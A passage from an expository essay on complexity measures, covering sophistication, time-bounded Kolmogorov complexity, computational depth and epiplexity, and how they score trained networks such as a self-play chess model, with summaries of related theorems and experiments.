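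Finzi and colleagues show that trying to fix sophistication by adding a time limit makes the measure worse. The naive version replaces K(x) in the definition with Kᵗ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. That program halts within t steps by definition, so an interpreter that runs any program for at most t steps is an acceptable model for every string. Naive time-bounded sophistication is therefore at most a constant, the length of that interpreter, whether x is a novel, a network or a file of noise.

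The clock also affects newer measures that start from the smallest two-part model. Elmoznino and colleagues measure the structure that appears when two parts form a whole by the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole, given the models of the parts. If the permitted models include the clocked interpreter, it can serve as the model of both parts and the whole, so the measure is close to zero for anything with fast near-shortest descriptions. Their experiments applied computable approximations to generated strings with nested patterns and images with a visible hierarchy. A narrower class of models can evidently detect structure that the general definition misses.

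### What this means for a trained network

The training record for the closed rerun of AlphaZero is ten million bits long. If that record is close to a shortest description of the finished weights, a program length and a time limit are enough to specify the model, which is "run any program of this length for 10³⁰ steps". The training record is the remaining detail, so the learning algorithm and the rules of chess count as noise. The strings that share the network's "structure" are the outputs of all other programs of that length, and almost none of them can play chess.

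Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as an example of what older theories of information fail to explain. Simple rules produced the network, but it is large and superhuman, so it would be wrong to say that it learned little. Sophistication separates structure from noise, so it was supposed to capture what the network learned. But it places no limit on computation time, so it can miss knowledge that took a long computation to acquire if a short program can repeat that computation.

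As with logical depth, though, the training record may be much longer than the shortest description of the weights. If it is a million bits longer, the clock shows only that sophistication is low at significance levels above about a million bits.

If training used physical randomness, the designers would have to replace the record with a description that unpacks quickly, such as a compressed copy of the weights file. Nobody can tell how much longer such a description is than the shortest one.

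A high score would therefore require a description of the weights that is much shorter than any fast one but takes an unimaginably long time to unpack. Nothing about training suggests that such a description exists. Antunes and colleagues report a common belief that strings without a simple model are very unlikely to arise in a statistical experiment, because such strings contain so much information about which programs halt. If training works like such an experiment, a trained network probably has low sophistication, but this isn't a proof.

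Some researchers doubt that the smallest model is the right idea of structure. In Antunes and colleagues' account, the smallest model can contain computational information quite different from what is in x, so it is hard to regard it as x with the noise removed. One proposed remedy requires a short total program that computes the model from x. Sophistication defined this way can be much larger than ordinary sophistication, and some statistical experiments can produce high values with non-negligible probability. But this remedy also fails to exclude the clock model, which meets the requirement because a program can, without looking at x, list everything that programs of a given length print within t steps.

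### Two ceilings

Nobody can prove that a particular object is highly sophisticated. The model is part of a near-shortest description of x, so its length is at most K(x) plus the significance level. A proof that the sophistication of x exceeds some large number would therefore prove that K(x) is large, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such proofs above a certain constant. Finzi and colleagues put that constant at no more than a few thousand bits for typical machines, while frontier AI models hold terabytes of information. They say this is why concrete examples of sophisticated objects are so hard to give, even though such objects must exist.

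For the same reason, the log n bound on closed self-improvement also limits sophistication and effective complexity. After a million rewrites without outside input, neither can exceed the first version's Kolmogorov complexity by more than about 28.5 bits, plus a constant and the allowance for near-shortest descriptions.

This is consistent with logical depth rising enormously in a closed system, because of how the busy beaver conversion turns running time into bits. The total running time of a million rewrites may be vast, but a program can compute that time from the first version and the number of rewrites. The time therefore converts into few more bits than the first version contains.

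### Open-ended evolution

Biologists and artificial life researchers call evolution open-ended if it keeps producing new and sometimes more complex organisms. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) uses sophistication to prove a theorem about such systems. The theorem is the closest this literature comes to proving that growing structure brings unpredictability.

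They consider a deterministic system that a program can simulate, with a state M_t at each time t. The system is adapted to its environment E at time t if

K(E | M_t) ≤ ε

so a program of at most ε bits can reconstruct the environment from the system's state. If the environment keeps changing, they require the system to be adapted to it at infinitely many times, not at every moment.

A system shows open-ended evolution under a complexity measure if, for every time, there is a later time at which its complexity is higher. This condition is too easy to satisfy for Kolmogorov complexity (K), because a program that prints every string in order satisfies it. Strong open-ended evolution therefore also limits how far complexity can fall. A later state may be simpler than an earlier one, but the permitted drop must grow more slowly than the complexity itself.

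By the theorem, if a system's adapted states show strong open-ended evolution as measured by coarse sophistication, the busy beaver form of logical depth, or ordinary sophistication at some significance level, then no program can compute the times at which the system is adapted. No program can even correctly list infinitely many of those times.

The proof resembles the argument for the log n bound. If a program could list the adapted states in order, the state at place i would have a two-part description, with the listing program as the model and the number i as the detail. Most numbers are incompressible, and for those this description is nearly the shortest, so the state's sophistication is at most a constant plus a term that grows like log log i. However high sophistication rises elsewhere in the list, it keeps falling back within this slowly growing bound, which strong open-ended evolution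 forbids.

Someone who believes that AI systems will outgrow their designers could read the theorem as support. If a system's structure keeps growing while it stays adapted, its makers can have no general method for predicting when it will next be adapted. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues add that no program can generate such a system's sequence of adapted behaviours, even from a complete description of the system, its environment and its starting state.

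But the theorem doesn't show that any AI system will be like this. It assumes an infinite number of possible states. A deterministic machine with finite memory and no outside input must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, so in principle a long enough simulation finds every adapted state it will ever have. Computer scientists do routinely treat real computers as having unlimited memory, and a laboratory can keep buying storage, but the result is still about what happens in the limit. At place 10³⁰ in the list, log₂ log₂ i is less than 7, so over any real system's lifetime the constants would matter far more than the growth.

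*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) repeats the infinite-state condition when it cites the theorem, then studies finite systems by other means. It simulates networks of 100 on-off switches for a million steps and measures how long each network spends in a succession of repeating cycles. A network scores zero if it settles into one cycle or never repeats. Networks that occasionally change their rules can score well. But the score measures recurring variety over a limited period, not growing complexity, and no finite simulation of this kind can show undecidability in the strict sense.

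The definition of adaptation is also too weak to represent skill. Untrained AlphaZero already contains the rules of chess. If the rules are the environment, a very short program can extract them from the untrained system, so that system counts as adapted before it has played a game. The definition doesn't limit how long the short program may run, so it can't distinguish a system that plays well from one that merely contains the information needed to learn.

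The theorem also does not rule out continued gains in capability. Its proof covers any endless list of different states that a program can produce. An endless version of AlphaZero with unlimited memory could require each new champion to beat the last in a match. A program could list the champions by running the system, so their sophistication could not grow in the sustained way the definition requires. Their play could still improve for as long as the game allowed.

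Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example of a system with strong open-ended evolution, a deterministic version of Chaitin's model of evolving software. It produces the values of the busy beaver function in order, so no computer can run it. They suggest that we could regard the biosphere as a huge parallel computer that approximates solutions to such problems, but this is an analogy they don't derive from the theorem.

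They also conjecture that the same limit holds for every adequate measure that gives random objects a low score. They acknowledge that Bennett's original version of logical depth may be an exception, because he described a program that generates deep strings. If so, a system could keep getting deeper while its makers could still compute when it would be adapted.

### Sophistication scores for the five objects

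| Object | Sophistication |
|---|---|
| File of random weights | Close to zero: a program that copies its input is a good enough model |
| Lookup table of memorised data | Low for unrelated facts, since the entries count as detail |
| Short program that tries every program | A few thousand bits at most, because its K is no higher |
| End of the hash chain | Close to zero for a 256-bit output, and never much above 256 bits |
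| Self-play network | A few thousand bits at most if a closed training record is close to a shortest description; otherwise unknown, though probably low |

Effective complexity gives much the same results as sophistication. Both measures correctly give the random file a low score, and adding a million more hash chains would not raise either by much. But the self-play network, which can beat Stockfish, also scores low if its training record is close to a shortest description of it. As with the hash chains, a short interpreter with a clock is then a good enough model of the network.

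## Description length under a time limit

A time limit makes sophistication useless as a measure, because a single interpreter that stops at the limit then fits every string. The limit works much better when applied directly to Kolmogorov complexity. The result is the length of the shortest description that can be unpacked within a given time, which is relevant to designers because their time is always limited.

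### Three ways to count time

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps:

Kᵗ(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x within t steps }

The last thousand outputs of a chain of a trillion hash computations form a string of 256,000 bits. Suppose the hash function's code and the instruction to repeat it come to 5,000 bits, no shorter program prints the string, and each hash computation takes 1,000 steps. With a limit of 10¹⁶ steps, a program can run the whole chain, so Kᵗ is 5,000 bits. With a limit of a billion steps, it can't. If the chain has no shortcut, the program has to store the first of the thousand outputs and compute the rest from it, which raises Kᵗ to about 5,256 bits.

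Leonid Levin's version sets no limit but charges for time:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p) = x within t steps }

Running time adds little to Kt, since doubling it adds only one bit. In the example, running the whole chain takes 10¹⁵ steps, which adds 50 bits and brings Kt to about 5,050. Storing an output instead would reduce the time term by 30 bits but lengthen the program by 256 bits.

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, proposed subtracting one complexity from another to isolate what they call the "nonrandom" or "useful" information in a string. The basic version of computational depth is the number of bits that the time limit adds to the shortest description:

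Kᵗ(x) − K(x)

For the hash outputs, it is about 256 bits at a billion steps and zero at 10¹⁶. (Theorists usually let t grow with the length of the string, but for a single network a plain number of steps is enough.)

Logical depth and computational depth describe the same trade-off between program length and running time. The logical depth of a string x at significance level c is the running time of the fastest program for x that is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. The computational depth of x at t steps is the number of bits beyond that shortest length that a program needs to produce x within t steps. By the definitions used here, the computational depth of x at t steps is therefore at most c bits exactly when its logical depth at significance level c is at most t steps. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2009) relates the two quantitatively and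 connects both to how far a string falls short of being random.

Computational depth is counted in bits, so useless work can score much lower on it than on logical depth. A single hash chain can have a logical depth of a trillion computations but a computational depth of at most about 256 bits.

### Which strings are deep

As with logical depth, a file of coin tosses and a string of a million zeros both score close to zero, because each has a near-shortest description that unpacks quickly. Since Kᵗ can't be much larger than the string's length, a string can be deep only if it has a short description that takes longer than the limit to unpack.

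Such strings exist, and Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues prove it without any unproven assumption. For strings of 1,000 bits, their construction can go as follows:

1. Run every program of up to 998 bits for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and cross out every 1,000-bit string that one of them prints. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁹ such programs, so more than half of the strings survive.
2. List the survivors in order and keep the first 2¹⁰⁰.
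3. Each of these has a short description, which consists of this procedure and the string's place in the list. The place takes 100 bits.
4. No program of 998 bits or fewer prints any of them within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, since step 1 would have crossed that string out.

The time limit therefore adds about 900 bits, minus a term of order log n, where n is the string's length. But these strings are only the first ones left over in a list, and nobody could learn anything useful from them.

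Deep strings are also very unlikely to come from a quick process. If each string x has a weight of 2^(−Kᵗ(x)), strings with short, fast programs count most. Multiplying this weight by 2^(depth of x) gives 2^(−K(x)), and these products add up to less than 1 over all strings, provided that K is defined using programs that mark their own ends. The strings with a depth of at least 100 bits therefore have a combined weight below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

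Antunes and colleagues use this sum to connect depth with hard problems. They show that an algorithm is fast on average under these weights exactly when its running time is at most exponential in the input's depth, apart from a polynomial factor in the input's length. Such an algorithm can therefore be very slow only on deep inputs.

The slow growth law for logical depth needs no assumption, but it is harder to establish whether a fast process can increase a string's computational depth. *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2006) shows that no efficient process can do so if certain standard conjectures about hard problems are true, and that some such conjecture is necessary.

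### Before and after a training run

Let D be what the designers have before training (code, data, seed and order of operations), w the finished weights, and T the number of steps that training takes. K(w|D) is near zero, as before, because "run the training" is a short description of w given D. Under a time limit, that description counts only if the limit is at least T steps.

When t is far below T, a program that prints w from D has to contain some of the result, so Kᵗ(w|D) is presumably large, perhaps as large as the smallest compressed copy of the weights that can be unpacked within the limit. Once t reaches T, Kᵗ(w|D) falls to near zero. The fall may be abrupt, because a snapshot taken halfway through training takes up as much space as the finished weights. A program that stores the snapshot and runs only the second half of training might therefore be only slightly shorter than one that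 stores the finished weights.

For today's largest models, T is very large. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. At a trillion operations a second, the run would take about 16 million years. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

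Laboratories usually keep these figures secret, so larger runs may exist. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reply to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest Claude models could still have taken more. McCandlish also said that many recent gains in capability had come from better algorithms and not just more computation. If so, T is a poor guide to capability, because a better algorithm can produce an equally good network in fewer steps.

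Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to w. Chaitin's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because Kᵗ, unlike K, is computable. But as with logical depth, the only known general way to prove this is to try every program up to a given length, which is infeasible for a real network. The claim that Kᵗ(w|D) is large therefore rests on nobody having found a shortcut.

If the claim is true, Kᵗ(w|D) measures the designers' inability to foresee the result without running the process, even though they know everything that determines it. The measure covers every bit of the weight file, so a faster training method that reached different weights with the same skill would not lower it. It also doesn't measure how hard it is to answer a yes-or-no question about the network, because a program can contain the one-bit answer.

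The gap closes as soon as training ends. The designers then hold w as well as D, and

Kᵗ(w|D, w) ≈ 0

for any t that leaves time to copy the file. They may still have no idea why the network prefers one move to another. A measure that falls from hundreds of millions of bits to zero overnight, while the designers' understanding stays the same, can't be a measure of that understanding.

Unlike K, Kᵗ can distinguish closed self-improvement from mere counting. With t fixed, it can rise by up to nearly the length of the program during closed self-improvement, because the rewrites can take far longer than t steps. It rises little when a program only keeps counting.

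Levin's Kt barely rises, because it counts only the logarithm of the running time. The largest known training run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so Kt(w|D) for such a network would be 89 bits plus a constant, if one operation counts as one step. The logarithm suits universal search, which needs roughly 2 to the power Kt(x) steps to reach x, but it hides almost all the computation between the designers and their result.

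### Short descriptions that nobody can find

A pseudorandom generator is a short, fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Equivalently, as Finzi and colleagues note, no efficient predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers believe such generators exist, but nobody has proved it.

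Suppose a generator has 4,000 bits of code and a 256-bit seed, and writes a gigabyte within a trillion steps. Kᵗ of that gigabyte is at most about 4,256 bits if t allows a trillion steps, and Kt is at most 40 bits more. For a gigabyte of real coin tosses, both measures are almost certainly close to eight billion bits. The scores of the two files therefore differ by a factor of nearly two million, although nobody without the seed could tell the files apart.

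Kᵗ and Kt depend on whether a short description exists, regardless of whether anyone can find it. A high score is therefore far more informative to designers than a low one. If Kᵗ(w|D) is a hundred million bits, no short, fast program produces w from D, so nobody will find one. If it is a thousand bits, such a program exists, but it may be as hard to find as the seed of a good pseudorandom generator. The designers would then be just as unable to foresee the weights as if the score were high.

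One can try to measure the hiding itself by using the description length of the seed given the output, instead of the description length of the string. Without a time limit, K(seed|output) is close to zero, because a short program can try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds. Under a realistic limit, Kᵗ(seed|output) must usually be well above 20 bits. If a 20-bit program could recover the seed, anyone could do so by running all the programs of that length, of which there are about a million. So the seed is deep given the output, although it is shallow on its own.

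*Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* shows that the opposite case is easy. If a logical formula has at least one satisfying assignment of very low depth, there is an efficient way to find a satisfying assignment. (The depth here has to be conditional on the formula. Otherwise a random seed would count as shallow, and the method would break every pseudorandom generator.)

*Computational Depth* defines a related measure of the gap between recognising a string and producing it. The measure compares the length of the shortest fast program that accepts x and rejects every other string with that of the shortest fast program that prints x. With no time limit, the two lengths are equal up to a constant, because a program can print x by running the first program on every string until it accepts one. Under a time limit, the gap may be large.

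The time limit may also break a basic law of Kolmogorov complexity. Without a limit, the information in a pair of strings equals the information in either string plus what the other adds, apart from a logarithmic term. Longpré and Mocas showed in 1993 that this law fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist, as *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on more than a negligible share of its outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since no published method lets an ordinary computer quickly recover the primes from the product.

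These conditional measures describe hiding better than Kᵗ(x) does, but using them requires naming the hidden description first, and designers who suspect a shortcut don't know the seed they would have to name.

### Computing Kᵗ and breaking codes

Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, tied this problem to cryptography by proving that one-way functions exist if and only if Kᵗ is mildly hard to compute on average. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) that is at least slightly larger than the string's length n. "Mildly hard" means that every efficient algorithm, including randomized ones, gets Kᵗ wrong on at least a modest share of long strings, such as one n-bit string in n³.

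The result is surprising because Kᵗ is easy to approximate. Most strings have no short description, so an algorithm that reports the string's length is nearly right. For strings of 1,000 bits, this guess is at most about 20 bits too high for all but one string in a million. Yet Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm only slightly better than this could break one-way functions.

One half of the proof builds a one-way function from the hardness of Kᵗ. The function takes a number ℓ and a long string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and returns ℓ and the program's output. This is easy to compute. Anyone who could reverse the function could find Kᵗ of a string z by using it in reverse to look for a program of length 1 that prints z, then one of length 2, and so on. The first length that worked would be Kᵗ of z. Liu and Pass also show that a method that usually reverses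 the function on its own outputs succeeds on most random strings, because every n-bit string comes out of the function at least about 1/n times as often as it would if all strings were equally likely.

The other half starts from a one-way function, which can be used to build a pseudorandom generator. The generator's outputs have low Kᵗ and random strings have high Kᵗ, so an algorithm that always computed Kᵗ correctly could tell them apart. But the outputs are a tiny share of all strings, so an algorithm that is allowed some mistakes might get all of them wrong. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator that lengthens its seed by only a few bits and loses very little of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm that makes few mistakes can't get most of them wrong.

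Liu and Pass's theorem also covers finding the shortest fast program itself, which is mildly hard on average under the same condition as computing its length. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) interprets the result to mean that efficient procedures can't reliably recover this information about a string's description from the string alone.

Designers who keep D have more to work from than the string w, since they already have one description of it. They lack a faster one. The theorem is also about uniformly random strings, and trained weights are very different from those. So even if one-way functions exist, the theorem gives no direct evidence that Kᵗ is hard to compute for a particular network.

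*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* lists several later results, some of which concern strings closer to those people care about. Ilango, Ren and Santhanam replaced random strings with strings that an efficient random process can generate, and tied one-way functions to the difficulty of approximating plain K on such strings. A training run is broadly this kind of process, but the theorem does not show that training is one of the hard cases.

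Other results change the problem or the kind of hardness. In a follow-up, Liu and Pass found a related problem that is NP-complete under randomised reductions, roughly meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. One-way functions again exist exactly when this problem is mildly hard on average. Allender and colleagues proved similar results for KT complexity, another measure that accounts for running time, and Hirahara, Lu and Oliveira studied pKt, a probabilistic relative of Levin's measure. Hirahara gave the first characterisation of one-way functions that relies on worst-case hardness. If some problems with quickly checkable solutions are hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist exactly when a version of Kolmogorov complexity for distributions is NP-hard to approximate.

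None of this proves that one-way functions exist, and such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. But almost all modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do. If they do, no efficient general-purpose tool can reliably find the length of a file's shortest fast description.

### Time-bounded scores for the five objects

In the table, the time limit t is high enough to print any of the files and run a few hash computations, but far too low to compute the trillion-step hash chain or complete a training run. The self-play network comes from the closed rerun of AlphaZero. Its training record is ten million bits long, and its weights file is several hundred million bits.

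| Object | Kᵗ | Kt | Computational depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| File of random weights | Almost certainly close to the full length of the file | About the same | Near zero |
| Lookup table of memorised data | Large for a long list of unrelated facts | About the same | Near zero for unrelated facts, but possibly large if the answers took long computations |
| Short program that tries every program | A few thousand bits at most | A few thousand bits at most | Near zero |
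| End of the hash chain | At most about 256 bits | At most a few bits more | At most about 256 bits |
| Self-play network | Presumably up to hundreds of millions of bits | At most ten million bits, plus about 100 | Presumably up to hundreds of millions of bits |

Kᵗ and Kt both give the random file a high score, as K does. Computational depth subtracts the noise and ranks the self-play network far above the other four, unless the lookup table holds the results of long computations. A single hash chain has almost no depth, but a million separate chains would have a depth of up to 256 million bits.

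Part of the network's score may have the same origin. Its weights contain traces of the random numbers used in training, scrambled by trillions of operations. If a short seed produced those numbers, the traces have a short description, but computing them from it takes a long time, so every bit of them can count as depth. If a physical source produced the numbers, the traces also raise K, and the subtraction cancels them. Replacing a physical source with a short seed therefore lowers K but can raise depth.

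## Epiplexity: the structure a learner with limited computation can extract

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity and computational depth depend on whether a short description of the data exists, not on what anyone could learn from the data. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which measures the structure a learner with limited computation can extract.

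### A model and a remainder

Epiplexity splits a description in two, as sophistication does, but here the model is a program that assigns probabilities. Given any string of n bits, the program must calculate that string's probability within T steps. It must also be able to draw random samples from the same distribution within T steps. Most language models can do both. A string with probability P(x) takes about log₂ 1/P(x) bits to encode, so the best model P* for some data X is the one that minimises

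|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the random source that produces X. X usually stands for a whole dataset. The two parts of the smallest total are the epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

For a million coin tosses, the best model is a few bits of code that treat every string as equally likely, and the remainder is a million bits. For a source that prints either 0101… or 1010…, both the model and the remainder are tiny. Epiplexity is high only if a long program saves more bits in the remainder than it adds to the model.

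The time limit rules out the interpreter with a clock that made sophistication useless for trained networks. Used as a probabilistic model, the interpreter would run a random program for a limited time and print the result. Sampling this way is quick, but calculating the probability of a given string means accounting for all the short programs that print it. Anyone who could do that quickly could break every pseudorandom generator.

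### What the theorems prove

Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches k random bits into n bits, and let ε be the largest advantage that any efficient test has in telling its output from coin tosses. For a learner limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε < H(G's output) ≤ n + c and S(G's output) ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. The entropy is nearly as high as it can be, and there is almost no epiplexity. The proof turns a good model into a test:

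1. Take any efficient model, and flag every string to which it gives a probability of at least 2^−(n−t).
2. Probabilities add up to 1, so the model can flag at most 2^(n−t) strings. Coin tosses produce one of these with a chance of at most 2⁻ᵗ.
3. G's outputs can't trigger the flag more than ε more often, or the test would expose the generator. Adding this up over all values of t shows that the model saves at most 1 + nε bits on average.
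4. Treating every string as equally likely already gives a total of n + c bits. A longer model can save almost nothing, so the best model is short.

The theorem requires a random seed. If the data are one fixed gigabyte, the model can contain the seed, and the whole description is only a few thousand bits long, as with Kᵗ, whether or not anyone could find that description. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that, if one-way functions exist, some N-bit strings have a fast program of about √N bits, yet no efficient search has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. A million-bit string would then have a program of about 1,000 bits, but an efficient search would almost certainly fail to find even one of 500,000 bits. Epiplexity therefore handles pseudorandomness well in data from a random source, but not in a single file.

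Another theorem shows that deterministic computation can create time-bounded entropy. The generator's output has at least n − k − nε − c more bits of it than the seed, so 256 random bits can become billions of bits of apparent noise. Neither Shannon's entropy nor K allows such an increase. But this theorem doesn't cover epiplexity, so it doesn't prove that computation can create structure. If a short, fast program can undo a transformation, the transformation can raise the total, S + H, by little more than that program's length, provided the learner also has time to run it. Finzi and colleagues advise people who make synthetic data to avoid transformations that are easy to reverse.

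The proven result about structure itself is weak. If one-way functions exist, some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, but log₂ of a billion is only about 30. The proof uses pairs of a random input and the output of a pseudorandom function with a fixed secret key. A model that contains the key predicts every output. A short model without the key can predict well for only a tiny share of keys, because otherwise it could be used to tell the function from a truly random one. There are too few short models to cover all the keys, so at least one key requires a longer model. The evidence that real data contains large amounts of epiplexity comes from experiments.

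### Two estimates

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the models and estimate how many bits it takes to describe a trained one. They describe the training process rather than count the weights, because even an enormous network learns very little from three sentences.

The simpler estimate comes from the loss curve. Before each training step, the network predicts the next piece of data, Zᵢ. Its loss is log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ), the number of bits needed to encode that piece with the network's current probabilities. Anyone who decodes the piece can train an identical network on it and go on to the next, so the losses add up to the length of a code for both the data and the final network. Subtracting what the same data would cost under the final network, P_M, leaves an estimate for the network alone:

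|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

This is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 bits per token over a billion tokens (small pieces of the data). The area is a billion bits. If the loss instead falls steadily from 5 to 3 over the first million tokens and stays there, the area is a million bits. On coin tosses the loss never falls, so the area is zero.

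The subtraction doesn't prove the estimate, for two reasons. First, both code lengths are only upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on the difference between the complexities. Second, the argument uses the law for the information in a pair of strings, which can fail under a time limit. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take far too long to rebuild the network.

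Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, supply part of the missing proof. For networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, and under a further condition that nobody can check directly, they show that the expected area is at least the average description length of the trained weights. The description uses a code suited to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce, and the theorem does not limit the time needed to decode it. Across 639 image classifiers that they trained, the area correlated at above 0.9 with the gap between a network's performance on its training images and on new ones. This correlation is a success for the measure but also a warning, because a network that memorises arbitrary labels ends with a loss near zero on them, which enlarges the area. Finzi and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by training on each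 example only once and taking the final loss from unseen data.

The second estimate uses two networks, a teacher and a student. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give the full method. The teacher usually trains on real data, while the student trains only on samples that it generates itself. At each step, a shared pseudorandom generator produces a numbered list of samples from the student's distribution P. A selection rule accepts one of them, in such a way that the accepted samples follow the teacher's distribution Q. The code records only the number of the accepted sample, which takes about

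KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log₂ Q/P]

bits on average. This quantity is zero when the two distributions agree, and grows as they diverge. Anyone who has the recorded numbers can repeat the student's training exactly, without the teacher or the real data. This estimate is rigorous because it comes with a real decoding procedure whose running time is known.

Producing the code can be impractical because the encoder may have to try about 2^KL samples at each step. Researchers instead calculate only the code's length, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training, according to Qiu and colleagues. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger than this length, but the two measures mostly rank datasets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither measure naturally provides a signal that takes little computation and that a network could train on directly.

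The teacher-student code rigorously describes only one student. The best possible program might have a longer model and a shorter remainder, or the reverse, so the code's length doesn't bound the epiplexity. The code also never shrinks during training, so it still includes whatever the student has forgotten. Even so, it clearly distinguishes how much a network has learned from how large it is. Qiu and colleagues compared networks whose parameter counts differed by two orders of magnitude and found that, at the same loss, the larger ones had shorter codes.

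### Three rules, three outcomes

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether closed computation can create structure. They updated rows of 64 black or white cells 48 times with a fixed rule, then trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the final row from the first. They used 100 million tokens of test data for each rule.

Rule 15 produces a simple periodic pattern. The loss quickly reached its lowest level, so the data had little entropy and little epiplexity. Under rule 30 the loss did not fall, so the final rows had maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling as the networks received more computation, and the data had moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

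The three rules are equally short, so K hardly distinguishes them. Running any of them for 48 updates also takes the same amount of computation. A measure of the computation spent would rank rule 30 at least as high as rule 54, because no shortcut for rule 30 is known. Epiplexity distinguishes a computation that only scrambles from one that leaves patterns a learner can use.

### Learning more than the generator contains

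A learner may even need a larger program than the one that produced its data. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on predicting the culprit's name in a murder mystery. A reader who names the culprit correctly must have worked it out from the clues, whereas the author could choose the murderer first and then plant the clues.

They tested this with random sequences made from eight symbols. A table gives the chance that each symbol follows each other one, and the networks see the table with the entries for none, some or all of the symbols removed. With the full table, the networks only need to look up the chances. With no entries, they can only estimate the chances from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was highest when some entries were missing and the networks had to do both, even though the program that generated the data never estimates anything.

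Epiplexity can also depend on the order of the data. Shannon's entropy and K are essentially the same whether the moves of a chess game come before or after the final position. For a learner with limited computation, the moves-first order is easier, because playing through the moves gives the position. When the position comes first, the learner has to infer how the game might have gone. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters on games from the website Lichess in each order. The position-first data had higher entropy and epiplexity when the networks had enough computation, but the difference vanished when they had little, probably because they learned only surface statistics that both orders share.

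They then trained a ten-million-parameter network from each group on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. On hard chess puzzles, the two did about equally well. On sorting positions into nine grades by which side stood better, the network originally trained on position-first games was significantly more accurate, although its original data had been harder to predict. The format may explain part of this, because the grading task starts with a position, as those games do. But the puzzles start with moves, which should have favoured the other network, and it gained no advantage.

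### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used the teacher-student code to compare web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and five billion tokens of each kind of data. Text had the most epiplexity and images the least. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Qiu and colleagues later added two controls, uniformly random strings and trivially repeating ones. Both had far less epiplexity than the images, and text again had the most.

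For larger budgets, Finzi and colleagues combine the loss-curve estimate with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. If the computation is ample, the epiplexity of a dataset of D tokens approaches

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ describe how fast more data lowers the loss. With their constants for language, a trillion tokens have an epiplexity of about 90 billion bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 2.7 trillion. For a trillion tokens of images of 32 by 32 pixels, the formula gives an epiplexity of about 5 billion bits. These figures inherit the weaknesses of the loss-curve estimate. They also depend on how one cuts the data into tokens, and grouping pixels into larger visual units raised the image estimates considerably.

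The ranking fits the common experience that training on text helps with many other tasks and training on images helps with fewer. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It trained a separate 124-million-parameter network on each of five kinds of text. The text's estimated epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with the network's average score on seven tasks it had not been trained on. With only five points, the p-value was 0.05, so the correlation is suggestive at best.

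### More computation, less structure

Extra computing time never lengthens the best total description, but it can move bits between the model and the remainder. A learner with more time usually finds more structure, though Rule 54 is an exception.

Finzi and colleagues repeated the rule 54 experiment with 64 updates and two kinds of network, one that predicted the final row directly and one that first wrote out intermediate rows, in 16 stages of four updates each. At low budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity rose as computation increased. The direct networks probably learned to recognise patterns that travel along the row and to predict what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. They had enough computation to simulate the automaton by brute force,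 which takes only a short program. Splitting the updates into two, four or eight stages gave no advantage.

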